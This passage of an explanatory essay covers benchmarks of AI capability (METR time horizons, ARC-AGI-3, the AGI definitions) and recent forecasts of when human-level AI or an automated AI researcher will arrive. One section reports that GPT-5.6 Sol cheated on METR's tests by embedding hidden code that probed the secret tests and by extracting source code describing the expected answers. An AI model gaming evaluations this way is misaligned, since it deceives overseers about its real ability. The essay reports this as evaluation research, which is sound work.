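| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
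| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had penalised steep curves and made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, this overstated the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the first four rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

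The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The essay *METR Time Horizons* adopts a factor of ten a year, but predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

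Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the trend line between the models steeper. On the old tasks, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

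### Time horizon and horizon length

People often confuse METR's time horizon with the horizon length in Cotra's 2020 model. Horizon length is how much experience a system needs in training before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helps, so a longer one makes the system more expensive to train. METR's time horizon measures what a trained system can do, and it gets longer as systems become more capable.

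The horizon length used to train a system can differ greatly from the length of the tasks it can complete. By Cotra's account, OpenAI's Dota program trained with a horizon length of about two minutes, yet it won games many times longer. Likewise, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that Anthropic trained it by waiting 12 hours to judge each attempt.

METR's results provide some indirect evidence about horizon length. Developers train the models METR tests largely to predict the next word, then on problems whose answers a program can check. If such training produces systems that can do a day's programming, at least some long tasks don't require Cotra's long-horizon training. This fits her 2022 argument that code makes most of the programmer's reasoning visible. METR's results are much weaker evidence about research in which nobody knows for months whether an idea was good.

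### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The data are thinnest for the longest tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks that it thought would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. METR compared estimates with actual times on tasks where it had both, and concluded that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four.

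Noise of this kind tends to inflate the top results, because the tasks with the highest estimates are disproportionately the overestimated ones. METR's tentative adjustment would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR says the true effect is very uncertain.

The fitted curve can also give odd results. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point further out. In a separate check, METR left out the tasks it had made public, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder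 to measure AI performance*.

Critics had noticed the problem earlier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 moved through the range from one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. However, a direct comparison between the two models is more reliable than the overlap suggests, because they took mostly the same tasks, while the intervals allow for the results METR might have got with entirely different ones.

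These errors matter a great deal when comparing two recent models or judging whether progress sped up in 2026, but they can't account for the long-term trend. The horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and halving the latest figure would still leave about 100-fold growth.

### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. He thinks the models' main weakness is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. A higher bar gives much shorter horizons. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. When METR first tested Opus 4.5, the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly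 five hours*.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at similar rates too. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about 13 months after the 50% horizon does. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks. Its graph therefore gives little guidance about work in which one mistake in a hundred is too many.

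### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol's draft answers contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

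The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. Its usual rule counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The usual rule seems right for most purposes, since an employer who wants a working program has no use for one that passes the tests without working. But a cheating attempt doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The human times don't show whether it could have, because they measure only how long people took.

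### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people it times are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by somebody who knows the project well. An experienced programmer might do it in much less time. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

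That goes too far, because companies do pay people to write programs and fix bugs. But the numbers don't transfer directly to other work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing about as fast. Self-driving was improving more slowly. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when automatic tests do, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

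In OpenAI's own research, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

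METR's formula, fitted to the midpoints of those two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles roughly every five months, which is close to METR's own trend, but both values are far below the 16 hours or more that METR had already measured for Mythos Preview. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points at each date are a weak basis for a curve, especially for tasks far shorter than two hours, so the 80% figures are only rough.

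In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion from the data OpenAI and Google have released. He argues that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap between the forecasts and actual performance is widening. He relies on results at an 80% success rate, where OpenAI's progress does look slow, but it looks much faster at 50%. Hours are also hard to compare between OpenAI's tasks and METR's, because OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own code and get more done in two hours than a newcomer would.

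METR has been adding tests that depend less on automatic checking. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it used five difficult tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

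METR has also tried comparing costs. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This method counts partial progress, but a contest with one agreed number to improve is still much more clearly defined than most research.

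### Scoring one ability at a time

A different approach starts from the abilities that psychologists measure in people. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, so the theory treats memory as a broad ability.

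Hendrycks and colleagues divide the list into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, and give each one 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. It could not recall what a user had taught it a week earlier unless someone supplied the information again.

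The total hides gaps like this one. If the score kept rising at the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would reach 100% in early 2029, but that rise came from areas other than memory, so it can't be used to predict when memory will improve. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, since there is no basis in the psychology for treating hearing as exactly as important as reasoning. Because the definition leaves out physical skills, a system could score 100% without qualifying as HLMI.

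Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a broader list, also of ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing how reliable your own thinking is). Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then report where each system falls in the range of human scores for each ability. This avoids a single total and shows whether "human level" means the median person or the best one. The framework is still mostly a plan, because researchers don't yet have the human results or good tests for several of the abilities. DeepMind launched a public contest to design those tests.

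### A test that people find easy

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what each control does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. It used only games that people had shown they could solve, whereas most people fail exams in law or mathematics.

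When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People who took the low March scores as proof that language models could not learn new games were proved wrong within six months.

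The scoring made the rise look more dramatic. At launch, a system's score on a level was a good human player's number of moves divided by the system's, squared. A system that needed ten times as many moves as the human got 1%, and one that needed 26% more got 63%. The improvement was still real, because early models failed most levels outright. The human figure of 100% means that people could solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100% under the rule for machines.

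On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. This harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information is available to the model as it plays. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies, but someone who wants to know what the complete system can do might reasonably prefer 99.9%. A person can likewise be tested with or without a notebook, though a notebook usually makes less difference.

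### Does the same score mean the same thing?

We can learn a lot about a person from a half-hour driving test because human abilities tend to occur together. Somebody who can park, merge and read road signs can almost certainly recognise a child running into the street, even if no child appears during the test. The examiner relies on experience with millions of human drivers to make that inference. If a machine got the same score, we would need to test separately whether it could recognise the child.

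The tests in this debate all rely, to different degrees, on patterns in human performance that may not hold for AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues use groups of abilities that psychologists found by studying differences between people, but nobody has shown that AI models' abilities fall into the same groups. METR uses the time a task takes people as a stand-in for its difficulty, although it acknowledges that this is a very imperfect guide to how hard the task is for models. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, as we would expect if something besides length makes a task hard for it. ARC-AGI-3 uses problems that people find easy, but Astra's success on them doesn't guarantee success on everything else that people find easy.

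Comparing performance changes the mapping problem but doesn't solve it. Moravec and Cotra had to infer an ability from a number of operations. METR starts with an ability, which is much closer to what the milestones describe, but still has to infer how a system would do at a job from how it does on a test. Researchers can check that inference against real work, as OpenAI has begun to do, and find out within months if they were wrong, but nobody can check an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s this way.

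However, a brain estimate gives the forecaster a target, which for Moravec was 1e14 operations per second. People can work on a project for years, and no one has established which time horizon on METR's scale, at what success rate and on which tasks, would amount to human-level AI. A forecaster who extends METR's line has to choose that point by judgment. If the time horizon doubles every four months, choosing a working year of 2,000 hours instead of a working month of 167 hours makes the forecast date a little more than a year later.

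## When do forecasters now expect human-level AI, and why do they differ?

The AI Futures Project chooses such a point openly and publishes the dates that follow from it. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group, whose best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones:

- An automated coder is useful enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
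- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only the last of these is a kind of human-level AI, and it sets a high standard. The group's April 2026 dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives much earlier dates for November.

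*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters. According to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the panel defines AGI as a system that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks about a "general AI system" that can pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car.

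AI companies mostly offer targets or their leaders' opinions. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a later date in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

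| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | Method | Median or target | By 2046? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coder | none stated | model and judgment | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | model, trends and judgment | 2027 | yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | automated AI researcher | none stated | company target | March 2028 | yes |
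| Hassabis, October 2026 | full range of human cognitive abilities | none stated | personal judgment | 2028 or 2029 | yes |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | none stated | about 1,900 forecasters combined | October 2032 | yes |
| Alexander, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | none stated | trends and judgment | 2034 | yes |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | science continues without major disruption | survey | 2042 | yes |
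| AI Impacts, December 2024 | full automation of labor | none stated | survey | 2098 | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI | arrives before 2100 | panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | no |

Lifland and colleagues also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on which of them you ask.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

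None of these forecasters publishes a date based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, though some survey respondents may have such an estimate in mind. Davidson's model and GATE still use a brain-based requirement.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Model uses effective compute, as the older models do, but relies on test results instead of a comparison with the brain. In its original version, a forecaster chooses the METR time horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model calculates the effective compute required to reach it.

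In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to grow about 1,700-fold, or 10.7 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this would take 43 months from February 2026, until September 2029. Requiring three years instead of one would add only about six months.

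The model ties the horizon to effective compute because progress may not continue at a steady rate over time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each tenfold increase in compute brings three doublings. On those assumptions, the automated coder requires roughly 4,000 times the effective compute of early 2026 and arrives in 2029. If growth in effective compute slowed to threefold a year, it would arrive in 2033.

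Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than this simple calculation gives, partly because he and his colleagues expect each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. They argue that a system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They admit that this argument is confusing and depends on what a time horizon means.

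The other reason is that AI speeds up its own development, as in Davidson's model. Better coding tools let researchers set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need computers, so faster coding helps less and less. After that, progress in the model depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model runs many simulations with different values for all these quantities, and each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgment. When the group released the model in December 2025, Lifland moved its median later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. His 10% date was 2027 and his 90% date was 2085.

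Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model but give different dates. When a reader asked why, the AI Futures Project answered that some of their parameters differ, but that the biggest difference outside the model is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that progress is slower.

### Measuring how much AI helps

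By August the group had become less comfortable with time horizons, partly because no one knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

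Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported about 4. At the same growth rate, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

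A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the results first, but one person's guesses about closely related trends are not independent evidence. The group moved its dates for an automated coder only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

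Three months later, METR's staff published findings from 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

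That is a bigger effect than it sounds. If half the time needed to improve a model goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments, AI would have to make the people nearly six times as fast to make the whole process 1.7 times as fast.

Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given such a large speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulations that matched that speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

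The filtered result deserves less trust than the simpler ones. When a model gives an observation a 1 in 25 chance, the few simulations that match it may be right, but the model or the observation may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The observation is also in doubt, because METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

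In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the findings but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Whom the surveys ask, and what

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, it widened its search from two publication venues to six and got 2,778 participants, about four times as many as in 2022, according to AI Impacts. Participants know how AI systems work, but few study forecasting. The sample may also lean towards researchers who are optimistic about their field, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises.

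The median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in December 2024. An 18-year shift in little more than two years suggests that the respondents had no settled view. Their answers predate nearly everything in METR's report.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so a change in the answers is more likely to mean that panelists changed their minds than that the panel's membership changed. But the experts disagree widely, which the averages don't show. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less.

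For some questions, panel members predict how other members will judge the state of AI. In 2025, the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the description of rapid progress as the closest match to the world of 2030. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after a reader complained. The two claims differ because everyone could expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" while the majority were certain that rapid progress would not happen.

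The 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor suggests that wording matters, but definitions can't explain every difference. The panel's AGI has to beat top professionals, but HLMI is harder in most other ways because it includes physical work and allows no extra cost. One would expect HLMI to come later, yet its median forecast is eight years earlier than the panel's.

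### What would count as arrival?

A forecast of AGI can't be graded unless it defines the term. Jason Lee makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test is unusually demanding, because a machine could do nearly every office job and still fail it, as nearly all office workers would.

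Some forecasts are about what AI will be able to do and others about what it will have changed, which also causes confusion. Alexander's median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only a 50% chance that it would be doing even half of them within the following ten years. Companies have to get regulatory approval, adapt the system to their work and trust it. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, similarly expects the "enormous inertia of the real world" to delay any complete transformation of society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. His argument is strong against early dates for full automation, but much weaker against an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could affect AI development while most offices carried on as before.

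### Will success on checkable tasks carry over?

AI's programming ability has grown fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. If that is right, a 50% time horizon of several years wouldn't show that AI can replace a company's programmers, who also decide what to build and notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

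Yann LeCun argues more generally that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. A model writes one word at a time, and each word has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is e and the model can never recover, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

The assumption that a model can't recover is false for much of programming, where it can run the code, see an error and fix it. Otherwise models could not complete tasks that take people many hours. LeCun's argument is stronger when nothing reveals the mistake, as in a business plan built on a false premise. He thinks machines need a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions, learned largely from video and other sensory data. In 2024 he said that getting all this to work would take years,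 if not a decade. Although he is a prominent critic of language models, his estimate is well before 2046 because he expects a different method to succeed.

Gary Marcus argues that language models do well on cases resembling their training data but badly on unfamiliar ones, and that making them bigger doesn't fix this. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that reason using explicit symbols. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks, one of which was writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

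In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. Asked about the bottlenecks, he replied, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). He had worked on self-driving cars, where each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, took about as much effort as reaching 90%.

Hassabis agrees with the sceptics about much of what AI still lacks. In April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, but he evidently expects researchers to solve them within a few years. The lack of an ability today is weak evidence about when AI will gain it, since some abilities appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step.

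### Does AI research speed itself up?

This question separates the forecasts for 2027 from those for the 2030s more than any other. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting developers to developing AI on its own, but disagreed about what would follow.

METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters about the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. The experts thought this more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were far more sceptical even on that assumption. They could accept that AI will do a researcher's job and still doubt that progress will speed up much, because a company with a million automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than before.

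Alexander calls AI self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast. He thinks it could fail for lack of compute or proceed extremely fast, and he doesn't know which because nobody has observed what happens when research talent is far more plentiful than compute.

METR's findings are the best evidence so far that the effect is real, but they concern people using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Still, the acceleration was larger than informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in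 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Can compute keep growing?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His argument is about reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word, but in reinforcement learning a model can work on a problem for hours and then learn only whether it passed, which is at most one bit of information for all that computation.

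Companies could accept this while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training, since they could increase it tenfold and barely change the total. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. Ord also finds that much of the improvement comes from letting models think for longer, which customers pay for every time they use one.

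Progress in 2026 doesn't test this prediction, because Ord expects the slowdown to begin later. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its staff changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and said they were not confident. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028. If AI automates research before then, the shortage may come too late to delay human-level AI much. If it doesn't, arrival dates forecast for the late 2020s could easily slip into the 2030s.

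### How good have the forecasts been?

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
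| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI Impacts' respondents: AI solves an important open problem in mathematics around 2054 | apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. This suggests moving their AGI dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, despite their worse record on benchmarks. Most of these results also come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they don't show whether the same people underestimate progress on messier work.

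Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Company leaders, by contrast, made predictions that were slightly too early. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by a factor of one to three gives a date between 2028 and 2035. This correction is crude because Todd based the factor on much shorter predictions. Hassabis has also said that he uses urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously.

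Events have mostly moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Its writers judged in April 2026 that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August they raised that to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted. They had expected that by then the public would pay more attention to AI and China's government would merge its companies' AI projects. Revenue has grown faster than predicted, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. By the November estimate, the amount by which AI speeds up its own development is also five months ahead of the scenario.

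The group's own forecasts have been less steady than this record. Its January 2026 dates were later than those in the scenario, and newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of the world. In April and again in August, he and Lifland moved their dates earlier, and by November they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Another surprising measurement could again move the dates by years, in either direction.

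Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one.
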